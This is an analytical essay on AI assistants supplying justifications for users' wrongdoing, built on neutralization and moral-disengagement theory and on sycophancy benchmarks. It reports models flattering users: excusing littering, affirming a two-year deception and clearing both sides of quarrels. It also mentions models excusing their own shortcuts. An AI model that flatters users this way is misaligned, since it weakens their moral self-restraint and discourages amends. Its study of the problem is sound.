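# AI assistants as a source of justifications for wrongdoing

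## Neutralization techniques and moral disengagement

A technique of neutralization is a reason that lets a person suspend a norm they otherwise accept, such as "I didn't really hurt anybody". The sociologists Sykes and Matza introduced the term in *Techniques of Neutralization* (1957) to explain juvenile delinquency. Moral disengagement is a closely related idea from social psychology. Bandura uses the term in *Moral Disengagement in the Perpetration of Inhumanities* (1999) for the processes by which people switch off self-condemnation while keeping their moral standards. Researchers have since applied the two ideas to conduct ranging from littering to corporate corruption and genocide.

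People learn such reasons from friends, employers and the wider culture, and they can now also get them from AI assistants. An assistant is a conversational AI system, such as ChatGPT or Claude, that answers questions, gives advice and drafts text on request. A user who has done something wrong, or is thinking about it, can describe it to an assistant and get back a reason why it is acceptable. An AI-supplied justification is a justification or excuse that an assistant writes for the user's own conduct, whether or not the user asked for one.

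Both theories try to explain why people break rules they sincerely hold. An employee who thinks of expense fraud as theft, and who would never take money from a colleague's bag, might still claim a £90 dinner with an old friend as client entertainment, without having changed her mind about theft. Sykes and Matza take their statement of the problem from the philosopher Morris Cohen, who wondered "why men violate the laws in which they believe".

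### Sykes and Matza's account of delinquency

Criminologists in the 1950s largely agreed that young people learn delinquency from others. In the classic statement of this view, the theory of differential association, Edwin Sutherland argued that offenders learn both the methods of a crime and the motives, rationalizations and attitudes that favour committing it. Few researchers had asked what those attitudes contained. The strongest school of thought held that delinquents had their own subculture. Albert Cohen, in a 1955 book on delinquent boys, described its code as a point-by-point contradiction of middle-class values. If Cohen was right, a boy who steals is following his own norms.

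Sykes and Matza gave four reasons for doubting that delinquents believe their crimes are right. A boy who thought theft was right should feel indignant or martyred when the police catch him, as a conscientious objector might, yet many delinquents seem to feel guilt or shame. Delinquents also tend to admire honest people, such as a pious mother or a forgiving priest, and they resent it when someone accuses their heroes of breaking the law. They have rules about whom they may victimize, such as "don't steal from friends". And they grow up dependent on adults who condemn delinquency, including parents who commit crimes themselves. Parents who train their children to steal, as Dickens's Fagin trains his boys, are probably rare.

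Some of these arguments are stronger than others. Sykes and Matza admit that much of the evidence for guilt consisted of clinical impressions from people who worked with young offenders. The point about victims proves less than they want, since a group could sincerely hold a code that protects only its own members. They accordingly conclude only that the delinquent is "at least partially committed" to the values of the society around him.

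Sykes and Matza base their own explanation on the observation that people seldom treat a rule as binding in all circumstances. Killing enemy soldiers is allowed in combat but not once they are prisoners. Many people who respect private property think it right to take and share out scarce goods in an emergency. Criminal law also allows exceptions, so a defendant can escape blame by pleading insanity, necessity, compulsion or self-defence without disputing that the law is a good one. Sykes and Matza argue that much delinquency is an unrecognized extension of these defences, in which the delinquent adds exceptions that seem valid to him but that neither the courts nor society at large would accept. On this account, the employee with the dinner bill can go on believing that fraud is wrong, as long as she thinks this dinner is an exception.

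Sykes and Matza thought that such exceptions also come before the act and make it possible, although people usually call them rationalizations and assume that offenders invent them afterwards to avoid blame. Someone who already has an exception has deflected the disapproval he would otherwise expect from himself and others, so he can offend without serious damage to his self-image. Researchers still dispute whether the exceptions come first, which matters because a reason that arrives only after an act cannot have caused it.

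They sorted the exceptions into five techniques. In the denial of responsibility, the offender may not only say he didn't mean it but also blame unloving parents, bad companions or a slum neighbourhood, until he sees himself as something like a billiard ball, knocked from one situation into the next. In the denial of injury, he disputes the harm. He calls vandalism "mischief" against owners who can afford the repairs, car theft "borrowing", and a gang fight a private quarrel between willing parties.

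An offender who admits both the act and the harm can still deny the victim by claiming that the other person deserved it. He may say that the shopkeeper was crooked or the teacher was unfair, and see himself as an avenger like Robin Hood. Sykes and Matza also describe a weaker form, in which the victim is absent, unknown or abstract, so the offender hardly thinks about anyone being hurt. They expected this form mostly in property offences.

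In the condemnation of the condemners, the offender changes the subject to the faults of others. He says that the police are corrupt and brutal, that teachers have favourites, and that the people who disapprove of him are hypocrites. In the appeal to higher loyalties, by contrast, the offender may still feel strongly bound by the law. For example, he lies to protect a friend, putting friendship above a rule he also believes in. Sykes and Matza point out that he faces a dilemma only because he believes in both.

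For Sykes and Matza, a reason is a technique of neutralization if it serves to deflect blame, whether or not it is true. A boy from a violent home may have good grounds for blaming his upbringing, and the local police may really be corrupt. In a footnote, Sykes and Matza repeat an observation that many delinquents know the sociological explanations of delinquency surprisingly well and are quick to cite their poor environment. Excuses can thus draw on widely known ideas, including respectable social science. Neutralizations therefore cannot be identified by checking facts alone, since "The firm can afford it" may be accurate and still be what allows the employee to file the claim.

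Sykes and Matza's theory has some tension in it, because they treat guilt as evidence that delinquents hold conventional norms, but the techniques are supposed to keep guilt away. The two claims are compatible only if a technique weakens guilt enough to let the act through and leaves some of it to return later. They say roughly this themselves, noting that the techniques may not fully shield a person and that delinquents often feel ashamed when someone calls them to account. They also allow that some delinquents live so far from conventional society that they need no excuse. They called the research of their day "scattered and fragmentary" and presented the causal claim as a hypothesis.

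### Later techniques

Other researchers have added to the list. In 1974, Klockars described the metaphor of the ledger, in which a person weighs his good deeds against the bad one and concludes that the good outweighs the bad. In 1981, Minor added the defence of necessity, in which the offender says that circumstances left him no acceptable alternative. In justification by postponement, the offender promises to do better in future and treats that promise as making up for what he does now.

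Kaptein and van Helvoort (2018), in *A Model of Neutralization Techniques*, collected 1,251 examples from the academic and professional literature and sorted them into four groups. A person can distort the facts, negate the norm, blame the circumstances, or hide behind himself by pleading ignorance, weakness or bad character. Someone who distorts the facts or negates the norm denies having done wrong. Someone who blames circumstances or his own weakness admits the wrong but denies being to blame. In the model, necessity is a way of blaming circumstances. Postponement and the ledger are ways of negating the norm, because the offender uses them to play down a breach he admits.

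The groups are ordered from the safest defence to the riskiest. An employee who fails to persuade anyone that the dinner was a business meeting can still cite her manager's instructions, whereas one who starts with "I couldn't help myself" has already admitted the facts and accepted the rule. Each group contains three techniques and each technique has five variants, which makes 60 variants. Kaptein and van Helvoort asked nine academics and practitioners to match 30 randomly chosen examples to the variants. The panel's choices matched Kaptein and van Helvoort's own in 85% of cases, and in 93% when only the technique had to match. That is good agreement, but 30 examples could test at most half of the variants.

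### Bandura's account of moral disengagement

Bandura approached the same conduct through the psychology of self-control. Young children behave well largely because other people reward and punish them. As they grow up, they piece together their own standards from instruction, other people's reactions, and watching how others judge themselves. *Mechanisms of Moral Disengagement in the Exercise of Moral Agency* (Bandura, Barbaranelli and colleagues, 1996) describes self-control from then on as a process with three steps. A person monitors what she is doing, judges it against her standards and the circumstances, and then reacts to her own judgement with self-respect or self-reproach.

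People restrain themselves mostly because they anticipate how they would feel afterward. The employee expects to feel like a thief if she files the claim, so she pays for the dinner herself. Bandura calls these reactions self-sanctions and includes the satisfaction of living up to a standard among them. The self-sanctions that matter for excuses are the guilt and self-reproach people expect to feel for breaking their own standards.

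Bandura and colleagues argue that self-sanctions have no effect until something activates them, and that people have many ways of keeping them inactive. They reject the idea, assumed by theories of the superego, that conscience is a permanent internal overseer. Two people with the same standards can therefore behave differently, and so can one person in two situations. Bandura identifies four points at which the process can fail. A person may not see the act as wrong, may lose sight of her own part in it, may overlook its consequences, or may think less of its victims. He groups eight mechanisms under these four points.

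#### The act

Three mechanisms change how the act looks. In moral justification, a person presents harmful conduct as serving a worthy purpose. Bandura's main example is military training, which turns ordinary people into fighters by changing their view of whether a particular killing is wrong, without altering their personalities or moral standards. Euphemistic labelling describes a harmful act in words that hide the harm, as when officers call dead civilians "collateral damage". Bandura also includes grammar, since a speaker can leave the agent out of the sentence or put an object in the agent's place. He cites a driver who told the police that a telephone pole had been approaching him. Advantageous comparison makes an act look minor by setting it beside something worse. Supporters of a law-breaking politician do this when they bring up what the other party did in office.

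Bandura considers these three together the most powerful of the mechanisms because a worthy purpose, unlike an ordinary excuse, adds self-approval as well as removing guilt. A person can then take pride in doing the harm well. Sykes and Matza do not develop this point.

#### The agent's responsibility

Displacement of responsibility means treating someone or something else, such as an authority, as responsible for one's own act. Nazi camp commandants claimed that they were simply carrying out orders. Bandura observes that authorities outside the laboratory rarely accept responsibility openly. They hint at what they want and avoid finding out how their subordinates achieve it. He also distinguishes two senses of responsibility, because a functionary may feel strongly bound to do a job properly but feel no responsibility for the harm it does.

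In diffusion of responsibility, a person loses sight of her own part in an act because many people share it. This happens when people divide the work into tasks that each look harmless on their own, when a group makes the decision, and when people act in a crowd, where everyone can blame the others for the damage.

#### The consequences

Bandura treats disregarding and distorting consequences as a single mechanism. People avoid looking at the harm they cause or minimize it, and if that fails, they attack the evidence for it. Distance from the harm makes this easier. He thinks that in a long chain of command, disengagement comes most easily to the intermediaries, who neither make the decisions nor see the results.

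#### The victim

Dehumanization denies people human qualities or attributes animal qualities to them. Greek torturers, for example, called their victims "worms". In attribution of blame, wrongdoers portray themselves as victims whom someone else provoked. Bandura notes that this is always possible in a long quarrel, because either side can pick one of the other's defensive acts and call it the start. He also applies this mechanism to people who blame compelling circumstances.

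Disengagement is usually gradual. People begin with mild acts that cause them tolerable discomfort, and the discomfort fades with repetition. Bandura tells of a prison guard who took part in 126 executions by gas. He strapped the prisoners' legs to the chair, a role small enough for him to say "I wasn't the executioner". He received $35 extra each time, which he described as a lot of money for baby-sitting. At first he thought about the executions after he got home, but he said that in the end "it was just another job."

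The eight mechanisms come from theory, and people's habits of excuse-making may not divide in the same way. Bandura and colleagues gave 799 pupils aged 10 to 15, in a town near Rome, a list of 32 excuses, four for each mechanism, and asked how far they agreed with each. The answers did not fall into subgroups. Children who accepted one kind of excuse tended to accept the others, and the researchers combined the answers into a single score. The common factor accounted for only 16.2% of the variance, so answers to particular items also depended on many other things. It seems safest to treat the eight mechanisms as kinds of reason that people can give, without assuming that they correspond to separate tendencies in people. The questionnaire also measures a general readiness to accept excuses, not the reasoning someone goes through before a particular act.

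### How the two lists correspond

In *Are Moral Disengagement, Neutralization Techniques, and Self-Serving Cognitive Distortions the Same?*, Ribeaud and Eisner (2010) compared the two lists with a third from work with young offenders and judged all three broadly similar. The table below follows their matching, with necessity and postponement added at the end. The last column applies each entry to the dinner, which is a suitable example because criminologists regard neutralization as particularly important for explaining white-collar crime, as Hoekstra, Huisman and van der Schee note in *Catching neutralizations*.

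| What the reason alters | Neutralization technique | Mechanism of moral disengagement | What the employee might say |
|---|---|---|---|
| The act | Appeal to higher loyalties (narrower) | Moral justification | "My friend has just lost her job, and looking after her comes before the expenses policy." |
| The act | None of its own; implied in the examples | Euphemistic labelling | "It's just a bit of creative expensing." |
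| The act | None | Advantageous comparison | "The directors charge whole holidays to the firm, and this is one dinner." |
| The agent's responsibility | Denial of responsibility | Displacement of responsibility | "My manager told us to use up the entertainment budget before the year ends." |
| The agent's responsibility | Denial of responsibility | Diffusion of responsibility | "The whole team files dinners like this, and three people approve every claim." |
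| The consequences | Denial of injury | Disregard or distortion of consequences | "A firm this size will never miss £90." |
| The victim | Denial of the victim | Attribution of blame | "They cheated me out of my bonus, so they had it coming." |
| The victim | Denial of the victim (loose fit) | Dehumanization | "The people in accounts are robots, and you can't wrong a robot." |
| The critics | Condemnation of the condemners | None | "The auditor who would object to this pads his own mileage." |
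| The available options | Necessity (later addition) | None of its own; between displacement and attribution of blame | "I had spent the last of my pay and had no other way to cover the bill." |
| The weight of the breach | Postponement (later addition) | None | "This is the last one, and from next month I pay for my own dinners." |

Advantageous comparison has no counterpart among Sykes and Matza's five techniques, and Bandura has no mechanism for attacking one's critics. Ribeaud and Eisner treat euphemism as implicit in the 1957 paper because Sykes and Matza put so many of the delinquent's words in quotation marks. Moral justification is broader than the appeal to higher loyalties, since loyalty to friends or family is only one of many worthy purposes. For example, someone who defends embezzling money by saying it funds a shelter for strangers is giving a moral justification, but the 1957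 description of higher loyalties, which uses examples such as siblings and gangs, does not cover it.

Dehumanization fits the dinner example badly. The robot sentence is strained, and few people file a false expense claim because they despise the accounts department. A more natural thought is that a company is not a person, so there is nobody to rob. This is Sykes and Matza's abstract victim. The thought weakens the sense that anyone suffers, but it doesn't degrade anybody, and Bandura would more plausibly count it as a failure to look at consequences.

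Even where the lists match, scholars classify the same words differently. Sykes and Matza treat "borrowing" a car as a denial of injury. In the questionnaire of Bandura and colleagues, "borrowing" a bicycle counts as euphemism. Kaptein and van Helvoort class the similar word "joyride" as a way of negating the norm. Excuses about blame are also classified differently. In the questionnaire, "it is their teacher's fault" counts as attribution of blame, and the claim that nobody should blame undisciplined children counts as displacement of responsibility. Both would be denials of responsibility in Sykes and Matza's scheme. Anyone counting excuses by type therefore has to choose one list and set a rule for sentences that fit two entries. The overlap matters much less when judging only whether a sentence is an excuse of some kind.

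Sykes and Matza ask how a person widens the exceptions to a rule, considering both his own disapproval and that of others, while Bandura asks how a person avoids feeling guilty. For the employee, the two questions have nearly the same answer. If she believes that the firm will never miss the money, she has an exception to the rule against theft and also expects to feel less guilt.

### Justifications, excuses and the terms for assistants

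Someone who justifies an act claims that it was right or permissible, while someone who excuses it admits that it was wrong but denies some or all of the blame. The employee who says that her friend's needs come before the expenses policy is justifying her expense claim, and the employee who says that her manager told her to spend the budget is excusing hers. Kaptein and van Helvoort report a similar distinction from Fritsche, who also proposed a classification. For Fritsche, a justification denies that the behaviour broke the norm, and an excuse denies the person's own agency. Sykes and Matza use "justification" more broadly, for all five of their techniques, including the denial of responsibility. The phrase "AI-supplied justification" has the same broad sense.

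Sykes and Matza distinguish neutralization from rationalization in the everyday sense, which is a justification or excuse that a person adopts after the act. Hoekstra and colleagues, however, describe rationalization without reference to timing, as a strategy for making behaviour look legitimate through seemingly rational explanations, and Kaptein and van Helvoort use the word interchangeably with neutralization.

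Social sycophancy is an assistant's excessive affirmation of the user's actions, perspective or self-image, beyond agreement with factual claims. An assistant shows it if it tells the employee she was right to treat herself after hearing only her side. A refusal is an assistant's declining to carry out all or part of a request. In the literature on excuses, Fritsche uses the word differently, for people's rejection of a critic's right to reproach them, much as in the condemnation of the condemners. An assistant can refuse a request and still offer a justification in the same answer. For example, it might decline to invent a client's name for the employee's form but add that the firm will never miss £90.

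## What counts as an AI-supplied justification for wrongdoing

An assistant can take part in a user's wrongdoing in four ways. It can write a justification on request, express approval without being asked, word a document to hide the harm, or carry out the act itself. All four could occur in one conversation about an employee's expense claim for a £90 dinner, but only some would give her a reason to think the claim is acceptable.

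### Four kinds of help

In the simplest case, an employee asks the assistant for three good reasons to charge a dinner to the firm, and the assistant writes them. She knows she asked only for reasons in favor, and so does anyone who reads the conversation.

Justifications are harder to notice when the user hasn't asked for them. *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) quotes a user who asked whether it was wrong to leave rubbish bags on a tree branch in a park that had no bins. OpenAI's GPT-4o replied that it was not, praised the user's intention to clean up and called it unfortunate that the park provided no bins. The user had asked only for a verdict, but the reply also gave them two excuses, that they meant well and that the park was at fault. A human who answered the same question pointed out that parks omit bins because they expect visitors to take their rubbish home.

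An AI assistant can affirm what a user did without giving a reason. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, give the example of a user who writes "I think I did something wrong" and gets the reply "You did what's right for you". The reply contradicts the user but probably tells her what she hoped to hear. The researchers also found that people often took neutral replies as implicit approval. Such replies may also reassure users, but they fall outside the definition because they contain no justification.

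An assistant can supply a justification through the wording of a document without stating it as an argument. For example, an employee asks for a line to put on an expense claim, and the assistant suggests "relationship-building dinner". This is euphemistic labelling aimed at the accounts department, but the employee reads it too and may come to think of the evening in those words.

An assistant with access to the expenses system can also fill in and submit the form. This helps her make the claim, but doesn't by itself give her a reason why the claim is acceptable. It may still give her an excuse, since she can tell herself that the assistant filed it. Researchers have studied this possibility in experiments on delegation to machines.

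Published counts do not always separate help from justification. For instance, Cheng and colleagues describe a user who makes someone wait out of spite, and they count a reply as sycophantic if it either encourages or assists the user. Models also produce excuses for their own conduct. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) compares the reasons models give for taking shortcuts with the categories criminologists use for human offenders. Those reasons are not AI-supplied justifications in the sense used here, because the user did nothing that needs justifying.

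### Three conditions for a neutralization

Some AI-supplied justifications are true and deserved. To separate these from neutralizations, one can require an answer to meet three conditions:

- The user's own standards condemn the act.
- The answer serves to lift the user's self-reproach.
- The assistant would have offered the reasons whether or not they were good.

The requirement about the user's standards comes from Sykes and Matza, who argue that delinquents still accept the rules they break. The requirement about self-reproach follows their view that techniques of neutralization deflect blame. Kaptein and van Helvoort likewise describe neutralizations as ways to argue away responsibility so that the person feels less guilt or none.

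The requirement about the quality of the reasons is added here, since Sykes and Matza also count true statements that deflect blame. Their approach makes sense for studying how an offender manages his conscience, but it doesn't distinguish a flatterer from an honest adviser whose correct answer relieves someone's guilt. The drawback of the added requirement is that it excludes some true answers that people use as excuses. If the employee asks how much £90 matters to a firm of that size, and the assistant truthfully answers that it matters very little, she may use the answer to excuse herself. Under the stricter test, that neutralization is her own work, because the assistant supplied only a fact.

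A single answer seldom shows whether the assistant would have given the same reasons in a worse case. Researchers can find out by changing the facts and asking again. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) describes a test of this kind, which is now part of ELEPHANT, the sycophancy benchmark that Cheng, Yu and colleagues introduced. The researchers take a conflict from Reddit's "Am I the Asshole" forum, where people describe a quarrel and readers vote on who was at fault, and present it to the model from each side in turn. In one case, the poster is angry with their mother for going out for drinks without making dinner. A model that clears both the poster and the mother has contradicted itself if one of them was in the wrong, but in some quarrels nobody is at fault and a model could honestly clear both sides.

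Researchers can also design a chatbot to justify whatever the user did. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) used a chatbot instructed to answer as someone who views the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable".

Transcripts show much less about the user's standards and feelings. The Reddit votes give a crowd's judgement of the act, which may differ from the poster's. People post there when they are unsure whether they were wrong, so most of them probably take the rule seriously, but this is an inference.

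### Hard cases

The table applies the conditions to five cases that resemble neutralization in some respect.

| Case | Do the user's own standards condemn the act? | Does the answer serve to lift self-reproach? | Would the reasons have come whether or not they were good? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A true exculpation | No, once the facts are clear | Yes | No, if the assistant checked the facts |
| Guilt over leaving an abusive partner | Probably not, on reflection | Yes | No, if the answer depends on the abuse |
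| A defence lawyer's brief | Possibly | No, it serves to persuade a court | Yes |
| A debate exercise | No, the user has done nothing | No | Yes |
| A dissenter who rejects the standard | No | No | Possibly |

As an example of a true exculpation, suppose the expenses policy allows each employee one personal dinner a year and the employee had forgotten this. She pastes in the policy, the assistant points to the clause, and she is right to feel relieved. Ordinary morality depends on such distinctions, and Sykes and Matza cite Justice Holmes's remark that even a dog can tell being stumbled over from being kicked. If the assistant would have reassured her without reading the policy, its answer was right by luck. She still did nothing wrong, so there was nothing to neutralize, but the same assistant would also reassure a colleague whose claim is fraudulent.

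People can feel guilty about acts that their own standards permit. A woman who believes in keeping promises may feel guilty for leaving a husband who hits her, although she would tell a friend in the same position to go. An answer that points to the violence relieves her guilt for a good reason, but crude measures of sycophancy can misjudge it. *FIGS* (2026), which introduces a rival benchmark, objects that ELEPHANT's validation score measures only whether a reply acknowledges the user's feelings, so warmth counts as sycophancy. In one comparison of two replies, the validation scorer flagged both, and only the scorer for accepting the user's framing distinguished them. Replies written to be cold did well on ELEPHANT, but most of them failed the *FIGS* standard for appropriate validation. An assistant can comfort someone without endorsing what she did. However, it can't check her story, and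 abusers also describe themselves as victims, so the useful test is whether the assistant would have answered a different story differently.

A defence lawyer argues for whichever client hires her, so she would have supplied reasons whatever the merits of his case. But she addresses them to a court that knows she is partisan, and a prosecutor answers them. Her brief becomes a neutralization only if the client's own standards condemn what he did and he uses the brief to quiet his conscience, for example by rereading it. Whether a text counts as a neutralization therefore depends on how a person uses it as well as on what it contains.

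The debate exercise can change in the same way. A student who must argue that shoplifting from large chains is acceptable has stolen nothing and has no guilt to relieve. If another student has stolen a jacket and invented the debate, the same speech can meet all three conditions. The assistant usually cannot tell the two students apart.

A dissenter rejects the rule, so she has no commitment to it that needs suspending. Besides conscientious objectors, Sykes and Matza mention early Christian sects as groups that fully believed in their own conduct. A user who thinks journal paywalls are unjust and openly shares copies of papers is also a dissenter. An assistant that agrees with her may be mistaken and may do harm, but it is strengthening a conviction she already has. Some people only pose as dissenters. Sykes and Matza note that when delinquents do feel like martyrs, it is often because others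 "get away with it". This is a complaint about unequal enforcement, which a person can make while accepting the law.

### The argument that assistants increase wrongdoing

The worry about assistants can be set out in four premises and a conclusion:

1. Self-sanctions restrain people from breaking their own standards.
2. A ready justification weakens self-sanctions.
3. Assistants supply justifications more readily than the people users would otherwise ask.
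4. Users take these justifications up.

Therefore assistants increase wrongdoing, or reduce the repair that follows it, such as apologies and amends.

To support the claim that self-sanctions restrain people, researchers need to show that people who expect to feel guilty offend less than others with the same opportunity. They also have to separate the effect of guilt from the effect of fear of punishment, because an excuse that reduces guilt doesn't change the chance of getting caught.

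Showing that a justification weakens self-sanctions requires experiments in which randomly chosen participants receive an excuse before they have a chance to misbehave. Interviews with offenders cannot establish this, because an offender may have thought of the excuse afterwards. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* cites Maruna and Copes's (2005) review of five decades of research, which concluded that neutralizations are common among offenders but that their causal role remains disputed.

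How assistants compare with people depends heavily on which people are chosen. Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did on average. For general advice questions, the human answers came from top-voted Reddit replies and professional columnists (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, preprint, 2025). Without an assistant, most users would have asked a friend, a sister or a colleague rather than a columnist, or asked nobody. People they know may be kinder than a stranger on the internet. Testing the premise requires those people's answers to the same questions.

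To show that users adopt the justifications, researchers have to measure what people believe and do after reading an answer. In three experiments with 2,405 participants, Cheng and colleagues found that affirming replies made people more convinced that they were right and less willing to make amends. But they compared affirming replies only with disapproving ones, which could account for part of the difference. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) has a better design for this purpose because it compares a sycophantic assistant with a neutral one. Two of its studies also include a third assistant that challenged the user.

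Showing that AI-supplied excuses cause wrongdoing requires different evidence from showing that they discourage people from making amends, because an excuse that comes after the act can still prevent an apology. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments considered imaginary conflicts or discussed past ones, so the results are relevant to making amends but provide little evidence about new offences.

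The argument also rests on two unstated assumptions. The first is that users bring such matters to assistants, and the evidence for this is fairly good, at least for personal advice. Surveys cited by Cheng and colleagues found that nearly a third of US teenagers talk to AI instead of people for serious conversations, and that nearly half of American adults under 30 have sought relationship advice from it. The second is that the harm exceeds the good, since an assistant that gives some users an excuse may talk others out of a fraud.

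### Older suppliers of excuses

According to Sutherland's theory of differential association, people learn justifications for crime mainly from close associates. He argued that a person becomes delinquent when the definitions he has learned in favour of breaking the law outweigh those against it. Associations have more influence when they are frequent, long-lasting, early in life and intense. Sykes and Matza regarded their techniques of neutralization as a crucial part of the definitions that favour breaking the law.

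Assistants fit Sutherland's theory only in part. A user may consult one daily for years, starting in childhood, but it does not belong to his circle of friends or commit offences alongside him. Sutherland also counted definitions unfavourable to breaking the law as well as favourable ones, so under his theory an assistant that usually argued for obeying the law should reduce crime. Assistants fit better with his view, reported by Kaptein and van Helvoort, that managers talk themselves into crimes through conscious self-discussion, because a manager can have that discussion with an assistant.

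Professional advisers give a more formal kind of permission. An accountant can find an exception that covers a client's tax return, and the client can later say that he took advice. But advisers charge for their time, and one who approves an obvious fraud risks a lawsuit or the loss of a licence.

The lax confessor is probably the closest parallel. Catholic priests of the seventeenth century drew on the work of casuists, theologians who applied general moral rules to particular cases. In *The Provincial Letters*, Pascal accused the Jesuit casuists of making almost any conduct permissible. In the letters of March and April 1656, a Jesuit proudly explains their doctrine of probable opinions. He says an opinion is "probable" if reasons of some weight support it, and that the authority of one serious scholar is enough, because a learned man would not hold a view without a good reason. When two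 scholars disagree, both opinions are safe, and a person may follow "the opinion which suits him best", even if it is the less probable and the less safe.

The monk passes on some justifications he does not believe. When asked whether he thinks people may seek out an occasion of sin for their own advantage, he says no, but assures the narrator that it is perfectly safe to follow the scholars who think so. He offers the reason whether or not it is good. The doctrine also excuses people on opposite sides of a question, much as a sycophantic model excuses both parties to a quarrel.

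Pascal describes how the casuists got around a pope's rule denying assassins sanctuary in churches. They defined an assassin as someone paid to kill, so the rule did not cover a man who killed treacherously to oblige his friends. They could also redirect the intention behind an act. For example, the casuist Escobar forbids a person to wish for an enemy's death out of hatred but allows the wish as a means of self-protection (passage reproduced in Law and Religion Forum, 2015). In Bandura's terms, the new definition of an assassin works like euphemistic labelling, and the redirected intention works like moral justification.

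Pascal wrote as a partisan of the Jansenists, a rival Catholic movement, and chose his quotations to embarrass the Jesuits. There is also nothing wrong with reasoning about cases, which is how the employee learned that her annual dinner was allowed. Pascal's complaint is strongest against the rule that a person may choose whichever opinion is convenient.

Assistants are more readily available than any of these suppliers. A penitent had to find a priest, and a client has to make an appointment. In *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans*, Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe talk with an AI system as instant, compliant and largely free of consequences, whereas norms of conversation developed among people who had to answer to one another. They hypothesize that habits from talking with AI may carry over into conversations between people.

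Privacy matters because having to tell another person is a deterrent. A friend who hears about the dinner may disapprove, and will remember it. Cheng and colleagues cite research finding that users already disclose more to AI than to people. The confessional is also private, but a priest can refuse absolution. The doctrine Pascal attacks takes away that power, because under it a confessor who refused to absolve someone relying on a casuist would put his own soul at risk.

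Assistants can also tailor an excuse to the details of a case. Stanford University (2026) describes a user who had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed. A model replied that his actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship apart from money. Few stock excuses would fit such an unusual deception. Pascal saw similar tailoring among the Jesuits. He said they kept many lax casuists and a few severe ones to suit different penitents. A friend can also tailor an excuse, but she may have met the girlfriend, while the assistant has only the user's version.

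The same reply also sounds impartial. The models rarely told users that they were "right" and tended to use neutral, academic language. People discount support from a friend because the friend is loyal, and from a lawyer because the lawyer is paid, but participants in the experiments of Cheng and colleagues often called sycophantic models "objective" or "fair". Sounding impartial may give assistants less of an advantage than this suggests, because identical replies influenced people about as much when the researchers attributed them to a human. If so, assistants matter mainly because they affirm users more often than people do and are always available.

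### The objection that excuses were always plentiful

People have always had excuses for wrongdoing. Kaptein and van Helvoort quote a description of neutralizations as "universally condemned while being universally used". Sykes and Matza held that delinquents extend patterns of thought already common in society rather than invent new ones. If an employee can think of "the firm will never miss it" in a second, an assistant that writes the same sentence seems to add nothing.

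The objection is strong for familiar offences such as padding expenses, where everyone knows the usual excuses. It is weaker for unusual acts like the pretended unemployment, for which a person may have no excuse he can believe. A person can also have an excuse without being convinced by it. The employee knows she made hers up because she wanted the money, and she may trust it more when an adviser with no apparent stake repeats it. This reply is plausible but unproven. A direct test would compare how people behave after writing an excuse themselves, hearing the same one from a friend, or hearing it from an assistant.

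## Whether excuses cause wrongdoing or only follow it

The argument about assistants assumes that self-sanctions restrain people from breaking their own standards and that a ready justification weakens that restraint. Researchers have tested both assumptions in studies that did not involve AI. Some surveyed the same people over several years, and others ran experiments in which they supplied or removed an excuse.

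### The problem of order

Offenders usually give researchers their excuses after the offence. Suppose the employee with the £90 dinner files her claim and later tells an interviewer that the firm will never miss the money. She may have filed the claim because she already believed this. She may have filed it because she wanted the money, then felt bad a week later and only then thought of the excuse. Or she may have half-formed the excuse at the time and improved it afterwards. The interviewer hears the same sentence in all three cases, and the employee may not remember which one happened.

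In Sykes and Matza's neutralization theory, the excuse comes before the wrongdoing. In their 2005 review, Maruna and Copes attributed the theory's mixed support partly to criminologists reading it as an explanation of why people begin to offend. They thought this reading made little sense because they did not see how anyone could neutralize an act before committing it. They proposed that neutralization instead helps explain why some offenders continue and others stop.

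On Bandura's account, people anticipate guilt, so they can have a reason to excuse wrongdoing before they commit it. For example, an employee who feels uneasy about a claim she has not yet filed already has guilt to neutralize. Researchers cannot determine from interviews how often people do this before a first offence.

Maruna and Copes's proposal is close to an idea that criminologists call hardening. An excuse that someone invents after an offence reduces her guilt, which makes her readier to commit the offence again. The excuse is then a result of the first offence and a cause of the second. If the employee decides in March that the firm did not miss the money, she will find it easier to file another claim in April. Bandura's prison guard, whose discomfort faded over many executions, may be an example, although one man's story is not enough to tell how much of the change came from his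 excuses rather than habit.

If hardening is real, an excuse made after one offence can still contribute to the next. This would matter for assistants, because a user can ask for reassurance after the act as easily as before it. The idea can be tested, because excuses that work mainly by hardening should predict later behaviour better among people who have already offended than among people who have not. The reverse should hold if excuses matter mainly at the start.

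### Surveys that follow people over time

Minor (1981) made this comparison by surveying 478 students twice, asking which excuses they accepted and what they had done. The questions covered minor misconduct such as marijuana use, fighting, being drunk and disorderly, and sex outside marriage. Accepting an excuse was more strongly related to later behaviour among students who had already done what it excused. Minor had expected excuses to matter most to students who were basically conformist and new to misconduct.

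Minor judged that his data mostly supported neutralization theory, but this result fits hardening better than it fits the claim that excuses enable a first offence. The result could also be partly statistical. If very few of the inexperienced students began fighting between the two surveys, there was little new fighting to predict, and the relationship between excuses and later fighting would look weak even if excuses helped those few to start.

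Agnew published a larger test in 1994, using the National Youth Survey, which began in 1977 with a representative sample of 1,725 Americans aged 11 to 17. He used the second and third waves, with 1,655 and 1,626 of the original participants. Few approved of violence in general or felt indifferent to it, but many accepted reasons for using it in particular situations. Agnew analysed answers given in the same wave and answers given a year apart, and concluded from both that accepting such reasons contributes to violent behaviour. The effect was most likely among young people who disapproved of violence and had delinquent friends.

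The finding that accepting excuses matters most among people who condemn violence supports Sykes and Matza's view that only people who accept a rule need an exception to it. This pattern would have no obvious explanation if accepting excuses were just another sign of a violent character.

Asking about excuses a year before asking about behaviour does not fully establish which came first. A teenager who had been in fights before the survey began may have picked up both the habit of fighting and the excuses for it from those earlier fights. *Rationalizing Delinquency* criticizes criminologists for paying too little attention to this effect of conduct on attitudes, which social psychologists had predicted.

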